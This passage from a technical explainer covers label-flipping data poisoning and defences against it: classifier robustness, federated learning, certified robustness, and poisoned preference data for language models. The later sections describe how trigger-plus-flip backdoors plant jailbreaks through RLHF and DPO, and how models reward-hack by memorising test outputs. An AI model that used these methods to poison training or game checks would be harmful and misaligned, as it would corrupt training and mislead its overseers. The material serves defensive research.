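A *multilayer perceptron*, a basic neural network, gave the best combination of accuracy and robustness. An SVM came close, and its accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were false. One type of boosted trees also did well, but two newer versions did not. The random forest was the least robust, and its accuracy fell almost steadily from the start. On clean labels, the perceptron was about as accurate as the random forest, at about 98%, and the SVM scored about 96%.

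Tolerating 60% false labels is easier with seven classes than with two. If the false labels are spread evenly over the six wrong families, 40% of a family's programs still have the right label and only 10% have each wrong one. With two classes, the wrong label would be more common than the right one. Three large families also made up 97% of the programs, so overall accuracy depends little on how well the models classified the four small ones. The image-based networks did badly, perhaps partly because they used different features from the other models.

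Other experiments give different rankings. In Lan and colleagues' tests on Android apps, detection fell far more for the SVM and the neural network than for the tree-based models. When Paracha flipped the labels of outliers, decision trees and random forests were least affected. In Paracha's separate test on a wireless network, an SVM lost the most accuracy (6.6%) and a perceptron the least (2.9%).

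The choice of flips also affects how easily an owner can detect them. *The robustness of popular multiclass machine learning models* reports that an anomaly filter found 63% of random flips but only 25% of flips that an attacker chose by clustering the data. An attacker who knows the model can also tailor the flips to it, as Xiao, Xiao and Eckert did against SVMs. An owner should therefore compare models on the pipeline's own data, using flips that match the threat model.

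### When the server cannot see the labels

In federated learning, the server receives only clients' model updates, so it cannot audit their labels or remove individual examples. The standard method, *federated averaging*, averages the updates.

The server could send each client the current model and ask how accurately it predicts that client's labels. A client with flipped labels would report low accuracy. But so would an honest client with many pictures that the model finds difficult. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, correct for this by comparing each client's reported accuracy $a_j$ with the accuracy its mix of labels predicts:

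$$r_j=a_j-\sum_k\pi_{jk}\hat A_k$$

Here $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of client $j$'s examples with label $k$, and $\hat A_k$ is the model's accuracy on that label, which the server estimates from all the clients' reports.

Suppose the model correctly classifies 50% of cats and 70% of birds. An honest client whose pictures are 80% cats and 20% birds should report 54% accuracy. If it reports 53%, the difference $r_j$ is −1 point. A malicious client with the same pictures swaps the two labels, so it seems to have 80% birds and should report 66%. The model's answer matches a false label only when the model confuses the two animals. If that happens 10% of the time, the client reports 10%, and the difference is −56 points.

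AntiFLipper also checks whether a client's update to the model's last layer points in an unusual direction compared with other clients' updates. It gives suspicious clients less weight in the average and excludes any it flags six times. It can exclude at most 40% of clients.

The main test divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients with moderately different mixes of labels. Eight clients, or 40%, flipped all their labels. AntiFLipper reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the best of six other methods and 44.2% for federated averaging. The runner-up needed 100 correctly labelled pictures on the server. AntiFLipper excluded all eight attackers and no honest clients in each of three runs. But its direction check alone reached 72.2%, so the accuracy reports did not improve accuracy in this setting. When every client had a similar mix of labels, AntiFLipper led the next-best method by only 0.1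 points.

On handwritten digits, AntiFLipper and three other defences all scored between 98.5% and 98.7%. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, warn that this data set is so easy that methods look better on it than they would on harder images.

The accuracy reports mattered more when clients had very different mixes of labels. In such a test without attackers, a version that used unadjusted accuracy excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients, while AntiFLipper excluded none. AntiFLipper was still less accurate than federated averaging, scoring 54.3% compared with 57.6%. Excluding attackers can also lower accuracy when they do little harm. When attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper caught all of them but scored 72.1%, below the 73.6% for federated averaging with no defence, because it also lost their correctly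 labelled pictures.

The defence adds little overhead. Checking the model adds 6.8% to each client's training time, each report is only 84 bytes, and the server's work takes about as long as ordinary averaging. However, the reports reveal how many examples of each class a client has, which some clients may want to keep private.

An attacker can train on flipped labels but report the model's accuracy on the original ones. When clients' data differed moderately, the direction check still caught every attacker who did this. When the data differed greatly, AntiFLipper caught only one of 24 over three runs, and the model's accuracy was 43.1%, no better than the 43.8% without a defence. Rahman and colleagues explain that a few clients then hold most of the examples of each class. If those clients are malicious, their own reports largely determine the accuracy the server expects from them. Honest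 updates also vary so much that false ones do not stand out. They did not test attackers who collude, and they warn that an attacker who also imitates the usual direction of updates might escape detection even when clients' data are more alike.

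## Proving how many changed labels a prediction can survive

Researchers test robust training against the attacks they can think of, so a new attack may still defeat it. A *certificate* is a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of labels. It holds whichever labels the attacker picks and however much the attacker knows.

### What a certificate covers

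Suppose a phishing filter blocks a message, and the owner has a certificate that this prediction survives 15 label flips. An attacker with full knowledge of the data and the training procedure could change any 15 training labels, and the retrained filter would still block the message. Sixteen flips might or might not change the prediction, because most certificates give only a lower bound on the number of flips a prediction can survive.

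The owner can calculate a certificate from labels that are already poisoned. If at most 15 of the recorded labels are false, correcting them would change at most 15 labels, so a filter trained on the correct labels would give the same answer. That answer can still be wrong for reasons other than poisoning. The certificate also does not show how many labels are false, so the assumption that at most 15 are false has to come from the threat model.

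*Certified accuracy* at $r$ flips is the share of test items that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for at least $r$ flips. If a filter classifies 950 of 1,000 test messages correctly and 600 of those have certificates for at least 15 flips, its certified accuracy at 15 flips is 60%. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same answer survives any number of flips. On a test set with two equally common classes, its certified accuracy would be 50% for any number of flips, so certified accuracy means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

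Certified accuracy also assumes that the attacker can choose a new set of label flips for every test item. This suits a targeted attack, but it is too pessimistic for an availability attack, where the attacker must use one set of flips against all test items. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, measured the difference on a network of research papers linked by citations, with 20 labelled papers in two classes. With four flips, they could not certify any prediction individually, but for the models they compared, more than 40% of predictions would survive any one set of four flips.

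### Splitting the labels and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get certificates from a vote. Their version for label flips has three steps:

1. Sort the training examples by their content, ignoring the labels, and deal them into $k$ parts like cards.
2. Train one model on the labels in each part.
3. Let every model vote on a new item and return the most common answer. If two classes tie, the one listed first wins.

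The split does not depend on labels, so changing one example's label cannot move the example to another part. The change affects only one model's training data and therefore changes at most one vote.

Suppose there are 100 models, 62 vote for "phishing" and 30 for the runner-up. The attacker gains most by moving votes from the winner to the runner-up, since each such move narrows the lead by two. After 15 flips the count is at worst 47 to 45, and "phishing" still wins. After 16 it could be 46 to 46, so the prediction survives 16 flips only if ties favour "phishing". The general formula is

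$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winner $c$, and the last term adds 1 for a rival $c'$ that would win a tie.

The proof requires training to be repeatable. If the same part could produce a different model on a second run, votes might change even if no labels did, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random seeds. The proof also assumes that no example appears twice. A mail provider that receives many identical messages would have to merge them first.

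A vote of $k$ models can never certify more than $k/2$ flips, which favours a large number of parts. But each model then has fewer labels to learn from. Levine and Feizi reduced this problem by learning features from all the training pictures without their labels, then giving every model the same features. These are their results on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures:

| Parts | Labels per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at which certified accuracy is 50% |
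|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 1,000 parts, each model trains on about five labels per class and makes many mistakes. The models make different mistakes, so the vote is still accurate, but the winning class's lead is smaller. With 50 parts, the median certificate is already at the maximum of 25.

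Splitting works badly when labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tried it on a citation network with seven classes. With 80 parts, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 78.8% for one model trained on all the labels. With 281 parts, the average part had only four labels, fewer than the number of classes.

They remedy this by creating extra labels inside each part, first by spreading the existing labels along the links between papers and then by adding the model's own most confident predictions. A false label can spread too, but only within its own part, so it still changes at most one vote. The extra labels typically raised accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The method relies on linked papers usually belonging to the same class.

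### Averaging over random flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues use *randomised smoothing*. Their smoothed classifier returns the answer that most models would give if many were trained, each on a copy of the training data in which each label is flipped independently with probability $q$.

An attacker who changes a few labels before the random flips hardly changes the mixture of label sets that the models train on, because random flips would often have produced the same sets anyway. No training procedure can then give very different votes on the two mixtures. If a share $p$ of the models agree on the answer in a two-class problem, it survives $r$ flips as long as

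$$r\le\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

If 99% of the models agree and $q$ is 40%, the limit is 19 flips. If only 90% agree, it falls to six. Reducing $q$ to 30% with 99% agreement lowers the limit to four, because the attacker's flips are then easier to distinguish from random ones. But increasing $q$ also makes the training labels worse, which reduces agreement, so the owner has to balance the two effects.

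Training thousands of models for every prediction would be impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use least squares to fit a linear model to features that do not depend on the labels. The model's score for a new item is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. They can therefore bound how often random label flips would change the predicted class, without training any models on flipped labels. On most of their data sets, certifying a prediction took about as long as making a prediction with an ordinary neural network.

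One test of the method used 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. An attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended model's test predictions by flipping at most 23 training labels for each one. The smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, compared with 392 flips for Levine and Feizi's method.

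### Solving the attacker's problem exactly

Voting and smoothing ignore how each model responds to its labels, so they may certify far fewer flips than a prediction could survive. An *exact certificate* gives the true number. Computing it requires solving the attacker's two-level problem exactly, which is hard even for simple models.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. They proved that deciding whether fewer than a given number of label flips could change a prediction is NP-complete. Their program instead calculates upper and lower limits on the minimum number of flips needed. It found that flipping two labels among thousands could make a linear classifier classify one handwritten 0 as a 4.

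Sabanayagam and colleagues showed how to calculate exact certificates for very wide neural networks trained on few labels. They start from the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, so training with a margin-based loss gives the same classifier as training an SVM that uses the kernel to measure similarity.

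This helps because SVM training is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solutions completely. Sabanayagam and colleagues add these conditions to the attacker's problem, which turns the two-level problem into a single-level one. They then replace each product of unknowns with equivalent linear constraints. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver can find the most damaging set of flips within the budget. If even that set does not change the prediction, the prediction has a certificate.

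Because the answers are exact, they allow a fair comparison between models. When one of the 20 labels in the citation network could be flipped, the best model had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 22.7% for an ordinary neural network that ignored the links between papers. If the method gave only lower bounds, some of that gap might have come from the method rather than the models.

The program has three yes-or-no unknowns for every label, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially. It is practical for a few hundred labels at most.

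### A faster exact count

In April 2026, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, removed this limit for a restricted kind of model. The attacker's problem is hard because flips can change the weights that an SVM gives its training examples. If $C$ is the cap on those weights, $Q_{ij}$ is the kernel's similarity between examples $i$ and $j$, and

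$$\max_i\sum_j|Q_{ij}|\le\frac1C$$

then every example gets the maximum weight, whatever the labels are. The prediction for a new item $t$ in a two-class problem is simply the sign of $\sum_i y_iQ_{ti}$, a vote in which more similar examples count for more.

Each label now makes a fixed contribution, so the best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1 to the current answer, for a total of 10. Flipping the first lowers the total by 8, to 2, and flipping the second lowers it by another 6, to −4. Changing the prediction therefore takes at least two flips. For 50,000 labels, the main work is sorting the contributions.

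The same paper combines this count with partitioning. The usual vote count treats one flip as enough to change any model's vote. Suppose five models vote 4 to 1. The attacker has to change two votes, so the usual count certifies the prediction against only one flip. But if changing the four winning votes would take 30, 40, 50 and 60 flips, the attacker needs at least 70, and the prediction survives 69. With many models and classes, a program finds the smallest number of flips needed in polynomial time.

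For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used features learned without labels and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained on a regression loss with strong regularisation. With ten parts, the predictions for half of the correctly classified test images were certified to survive at least 219 label flips. With 1,000 parts and the same kind of model, the median was 173 flips. The paper's main result is this increase of up to 26.5% in the median number of certified flips, using a hundredth as many parts.

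The comparison shows that some models do not need heavy partitioning, but it does not set a new record. Levine and Feizi's 1,000-part vote, which used a different final classifier, certified a median of 392 flips across all test pictures, including those it got wrong. The benefit of using fewer parts also depends on regularisation. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues made it weak, each model was easy to change and more parts gave better certificates.

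They also certified a single SVM trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels. Some of its predictions survived 1,000 label flips, whereas a vote of 1,000 models under the usual count cannot certify more than 500. The low cap on weights may reduce accuracy somewhat. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call the accuracy competitive, but Gosch and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with theirs, list the lost accuracy as a drawback.

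### What the proofs assume

The exact certificates hold for networks of infinite width. For a real network, the bound on the gap between its output and the SVM's shrinks roughly in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt w$, where $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer. Widening a network from 1,000 units to a million would make this bound about 16 times smaller, but no finite width makes it zero. The CIFAR-10 network also had no nonlinear activation, which normally lets a neural network learn more than a linear model can. The results therefore do not certify the deep networks that most owners use. Voting, by contrast, works with any repeatable training procedure.

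The label certificates assume that the attacker changes only labels. Someone who uses label spoofing or a clean-label attack may also change the features or how the examples divide into parts. For such attacks, Levine and Feizi have a version of their vote that trains each model only on its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, its accuracy was 70.2%, and its certified accuracy fell to 50% at nine added or removed images. A label flip counts as one removal and one addition, so nine changes cover only four flips.

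Another approach follows the model's parameters through training. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) calculates the lowest and highest values each parameter could have after a training step, given every permitted change to the data. The next step starts from those ranges. This method can cover altered features as well as labels, but every step requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter, or 2,000 for a model with 1,000 parameters. Calculating exact ranges over the whole of training would be infeasible, so the ranges are wider than necessary. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a framework for exact certificates that does not change the standard training procedure.

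A certificate applies to one exact test input, so a certificate for a picture of a truck does not automatically cover the same picture with a backdoor trigger added. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) notes that a certificate against backdoors has to allow for both the poisoned training data and the trigger.

The owner can still calculate a separate certificate for the altered picture when it arrives. If the certificate covers as many label changes as the attacker could have made, a model trained on clean labels would have given the same answer. The answer was therefore not caused by a backdoor, but the trigger may fool a clean model too. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against backdoors if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

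### Certified budgets and attack budgets

The certificates on CIFAR-10 cover fewer flips than the strongest attacks use:

| Certificate or attack | Flips | Share of 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, half of test pictures | 175 | 0.35% |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, ten parts, half of correctly classified pictures | 219 | 0.44% |
| Levine and Feizi, 1,000 parts, half of test pictures | 392 | 0.78% |
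| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, one SVM, some pictures | 1,000 | 2% |
| The FLIP backdoor attack | 1,500 | 3% |
| The criminal group in the phishing example | 1,600 | 3.2% |

An attack that exceeds the certified budget may still fail, but the owner has no proof that it will. To certify 1,500 flips with Levine and Feizi's vote, an owner would need to split the training set into at least 3,000 parts of about 17 pictures each, and every model would have to agree.

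Bursztein described the false reports sent to Gmail as massive in number, so they would probably have exceeded the limit of a certificate covering a few hundred flips. Certificates are better suited to small targeted attacks, such as the 23 flips that defeated the undefended dog and fish classifier.

An owner can also count a more useful unit than single labels. Gosch and colleagues prove that the vote count works for any items an attacker might poison, as long as each item is assigned to a part without regard to the other items. The phishing provider could therefore put all of an account's reports in the same part. The group's 1,500 false reports come from 300 accounts, so they could change at most 300 votes. With 1,000 models, the prediction for a message would survive those changes if the vote were 801 to 199. The provider would still have to deal with the 100 or so false labels from unreported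 mail, and the group could open more accounts.

### When a certificate is worth its cost

Levine and Feizi's 1,000 CIFAR-10 models took about 20 seconds each to train. That is five and a half hours in total on one graphics processor, plus the time to learn the features. An owner can train the models in parallel, but every new item has to go through all 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' combined method took from about five seconds to two minutes per CIFAR-10 picture, depending on the number of parts. At five seconds each, 1,000 test items would take less than an hour and a half, but 10 million emails would take more than a year and a half of computing.

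Certification is easiest to justify when an owner already uses a frozen encoder with a simple classifier on top, and when access controls limit an attacker to a few hundred labels or accounts. Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend certificates for each prediction in decisions such as loans and parole, where high average accuracy does not protect the person whose case the attacker chose. A lender that expects at most 50 false labels could automate only the decisions whose certificates cover at least 50 changed labels, and send the other applications to a person. If most applications did not meet that threshold, the lender would need nearly as many reviewers as before, on top of the expense of certification.

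## Protecting the labels that train language models

The labels that train a chatbot can be whole written answers, or records of which of two answers somebody preferred. An attacker can falsify these, just as they can falsify the labels that train a spam filter, each of which is one word from a short list.

A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage needs no separate labels, because the text itself supplies each answer. Labels come afterwards, in four forms:

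| Kind of label | What it records | Who can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A good answer to a request | Whoever writes or edits the answer |
| Human preference | Which of two answers a person judged better | The annotator, or anyone who can edit the record |
| Score from another model | How well an answer meets a standard | Whoever can change the scoring model or its instructions |
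| Automatic check | Whether an answer passes a test | Whoever writes the test |

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the chatbot to imitate demonstrations. They use preferences in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot, often with an algorithm called PPO, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), they train the chatbot on the preferences without a reward model.

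### What one flipped preference does

A label flip in preference data swaps the two answers, so the record shows the worse one as the winner. Both RLHF and DPO commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which converts a difference in scores into a probability:

$$\Pr(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)=\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r(y_w)-r(y_l),\qquad L=-\ln\sigma(d)$$

Here $y_w$ is the recorded winner, $y_l$ is the loser, $r$ is the reward model's score and $L$ is the loss. DPO calculates $d$ from the probabilities that the chatbot $\pi$ and its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give to each answer:

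$$d=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the chatbot stays to its starting version.

Suppose a reward model scores a good answer 3 and a bad one 1, which gives the good answer an 88% chance of being preferred. If the label is correct, the loss is 0.13, and its gradient with respect to the gap between the scores, $d$, has size 0.12 and widens the gap. If someone has flipped the label, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient narrows the gap and is about seven times as large, at 0.88.

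The two pulls always add up to 1, so flipping a label changes the total pull by the same amount throughout training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a version of this for DPO with a *log-linear* model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, a flip shifts the training gradient by $\beta v$, where $v$ is the difference between the two answers' features.

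An attacker can use this fact to plan a set of flips, but a defender can use it before training starts to calculate how much damage each flip could do. In this setting, no flip shifts the gradient by more than $2\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an attack that needs a total shift of 100 needs at least 500 flips.

### Experiments with poisoned preferences

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is the best-known early study. It used about 42,500 preference pairs published by Anthropic, in which people chose the more harmless of two answers. The simulated attacker added a trigger to some prompts and flipped the labels on those pairs.

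Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs (212 pairs) reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall even with 10% poisoned. Passing the backdoor on to the finished chatbot was much harder, and required poisoning about 5% of the pairs for LLaMA-2 models of up to 13 billion parameters.

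*Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned reward models stayed accurate on clean comparisons, so ordinary accuracy is a poor warning sign of poisoning. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), flipped rankings led a chatbot to give longer answers to 70.15% of test prompts that began with the trigger word "How".

DPO seems easier to poison than PPO. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on auditing preference data, cites earlier work in which 0.5% poisoned pairs were enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, compared the two methods on Llama-3 and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They poisoned demonstrations of refusing harmful requests, preference pairs, or both:

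| Training after the demonstrations | Refusal demonstrations poisoned | Preference pairs flipped | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5% | None | Near zero |
| DPO | None | 2% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.5% | 1% | Near 100% |
| PPO | 2% | None | Near zero |
| PPO | None | 5% | No meaningful success |
| PPO | 2% | 5% | The backdoor worked |

The figures for flipped preference pairs under DPO come from the smallest model. An owner who tested the demonstrations and the preferences separately could have concluded that both were harmless. The 0.5% is only about 23 of the 4,500 refusal demonstrations.

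In these tests, clean preference training seemed to remove the backdoor planted by the demonstrations, but it does not always do so. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning. Training a small Qwen model on 10,000 clean preference pairs still left the attack's success rate above 50%.

A benchmark gain does not rule out poisoning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an October experiment that trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Both models improved on the ordinary benchmark while learning to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs, although the attack had limited success on new prompts.

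### Checking preference annotators

Repeated votes and hidden test questions work for preference labels too, but honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned reward model matched the annotators' choices on only 73% of test pairs. If an owner used a model like this to audit 42,500 pairs, 5% of them flipped, and flagged every label that differs from the model's prediction, the audit would catch about 1,550 flips but also flag 10,900 correct labels, for a precision of 12%. This assumes that the flipped pairs are no easier to judge than the rest.

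*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is right and gives doubtful pairs less weight in training, rather than making a yes-or-no decision about each label. In one example, the task was to reply with a single category number. The response labelled as the winner gave the right number followed by a long string of irrelevant text, and the method gave that label a confidence of 0.037.

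Rando and Tramèr suggest a simpler control, which is to have different people write the prompts and rank the answers. In Anthropic's data, the same annotator did both, so one dishonest person could add a trigger and flip the label. If the jobs are split, an honest ranker will usually choose the safe answer even when the prompt contains a trigger. With random assignment, a group that makes up 5% of annotators would control both jobs on only 0.25% of pairs. Rando and Tramèr did not test this arrangement.

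### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If labels flip at random and the owner knows how often, training can cancel the effect on average. Let $L$ be the loss with the two answers in their true order and $L'$ the loss with them swapped. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flip, ordinary training minimises, on average, $(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon L'$ instead of $L$. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives a loss that corrects for this.

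The corrected loss combines the loss on the recorded order, with weight $a$, and the loss on the reverse order, with weight $b$. Its average over random flips should equal $L$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)(aL+bL')+\varepsilon(aL'+bL)=L$$

The terms in $L$ must add up to 1 and those in $L'$ to 0:

$$(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b=1,\qquad \varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b=0$$

Solving these equations gives the robust DPO loss:

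$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}}-\varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If 30% of labels flip, the weights are 1.75 and −0.75. For the pair with scores of 3 and 1, the corrected loss is −1.37 when the label is right and 3.63 when it is wrong. The average is 0.7 × (−1.37) + 0.3 × 3.63 = 0.13, which matches the loss on the true label. The same formula works for training a reward model.

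The derivation assumes that every pair flips independently with the same known probability $\varepsilon$, which must be below one half. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation. The correction also needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as training on clean labels, or about 6 times as much at a 30% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

One experiment tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them flipped at random. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews. Ordinary DPO averaged a reward of 0.88, while robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. With a reward model and PPO, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94.

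### When the attacker chooses the pairs

A correction that assumes labels are flipped at random can make an attack worse when the attacker chooses which pairs to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) showed this in October in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, using 160,000 pairs of Reddit posts. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most, and on pairs chosen to move the model towards a particular target.

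The table shows how much each trained model's preferences among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data. Zero means no difference.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
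| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO was the best method against randomly flipped labels and the worst against targeted flips. Compared with ordinary DPO, it adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.75 at a 30% flip rate, to each recorded label's weight in the gradient. Random flips are scattered, so the added weight largely cancels their damage. Targeted flips all push the model in one direction, and the added weight strengthens each of them.

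The researchers' own method, *trimming*, deletes the $K$ pairs whose flips could do the most damage, without trying to identify the false labels. $K$ is the largest number of flips the owner expects. If $N$ is the number of pairs and $\delta$ is the largest possible gradient shift from any one remaining pair, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$. Deleting correct labels adds a separate error.

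Trimming worked very well against the highest-impact attack because it deleted exactly the flipped pairs. Against the targeted attack, it deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than no defence until the researchers added a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *WDPO*, an older method designed for data whose preferences differ from those of future users, did best against the targeted attack but was among the least accurate on clean data.

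In smaller tests on three data sets, every method with the penalty did worse than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped only 5% of labels. The main experiments used a linear model on top of a frozen encoder, so they do not show how well these defences protect a full chatbot. The distances also do not measure the quality of the answers.

Other losses are designed to detect suspicious pairs during training. *Dr. DPO*, introduced by *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, so, like a trimmed loss, it can discount honest labels. It scored 1.066 against Yang and colleagues' targeted attack. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that *Dr. DPO* fails a formal test of robustness to flipped pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that lets the chance of a flip vary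 from pair to pair, which is closer to what an attacker does.

### Several reward models and certified votes

An owner can train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that one faulty model has less influence. The scores must first be made comparable, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. One model might score two answers 3 and 1 while another scores them 13 and 11, and the lowest score would then always come from the first model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) solves this with a small penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

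That paper found that ensembles reduced the problem of chatbots exploiting a reward model's mistakes but did not eliminate it, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still describes exploitable blind spots. If the labels are poisoned, the models in an ensemble are likely to share the same mistakes because they were trained on the same false labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) gives more weight to confident reward models, but this could backfire, because Rando and Tramèr's reward models became more confident in their wrong answers as the share of poisoned data grew.

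Training each model on separate data makes it possible to certify that limited poisoning won't change the models' combined vote, as with the voting classifiers that Levine and Feizi introduced. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divide preference data into 20 parts, train a language model on each, and have the models vote on every token. If all 20 agree, no nine changes to the training data can change that token. Text is harder to certify than a category because changing one token can change everything after it. In their preference experiments, the certificates covered sequences of eight tokens.

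Harmless changes in wording matter less than harmful answers, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many votes would have to change to produce one particular token. Suppose 10 models start an answer with "No", 8 with "Sorry" and 2 with "Sure". Moving one vote from "No" to "Sorry" creates a tie, but at least five votes would have to move to "Sure" for it to tie for first place.

Voting also reduced the success of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. However, all the models have to run for every token, which makes answers slow and expensive. The limit of nine changes is also small compared with the 212 poisoned pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model. For reward models alone, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates certificates against an attacker who adapts as new ratings arrive, but only for a simple linear model.

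### Graders built from written rules

A developer can replace some human preference labels by grading answers against fixed rules written by experts. OpenAI's *rule-based rewards* use rules such as "refusals should not be judgmental", and a language model judges whether each answer follows them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method achieved an F1 score of 97.1 for balancing safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. OpenAI still needed a small amount of human data to build the safety grader, and it combined the grader's scores with those of a reward model trained on preferences for helpful answers.

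Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, introduced in 2022, gives a language model a written list of principles and has it choose which of two answers follows them better. In the original version, these choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the preferences for helpfulness. A dishonest annotator could therefore still flip helpfulness preferences, but not harmlessness labels. Someone able to edit the principles or the grading model could affect every harmlessness label.

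*Verifiable checks* need no judge, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run code against tests. GRPO is a training method that often uses such checks, and Sanderson and colleagues consider it robust to poisoned preference data in the setting they study.

A model can also learn to pass a check without doing the task, which is known as *reward hacking*. If ten tests always use the same inputs, a program that stores the ten expected outputs will pass them all and fail on everything else. If a check looks only at the final answer to a four-option question, a random guess will pass 25% of the time. Fresh test inputs and human review of a sample of passing answers make reward hacking harder.

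Learning to game a check can also affect unrelated behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, 20% of which showed an assistant gaming the stated criteria for harmless tasks such as writing a poem. Those examples came with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When the researchers gave the trained model that instruction with unrelated questions, 15.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training.

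### Why 250 documents are not 250 labels

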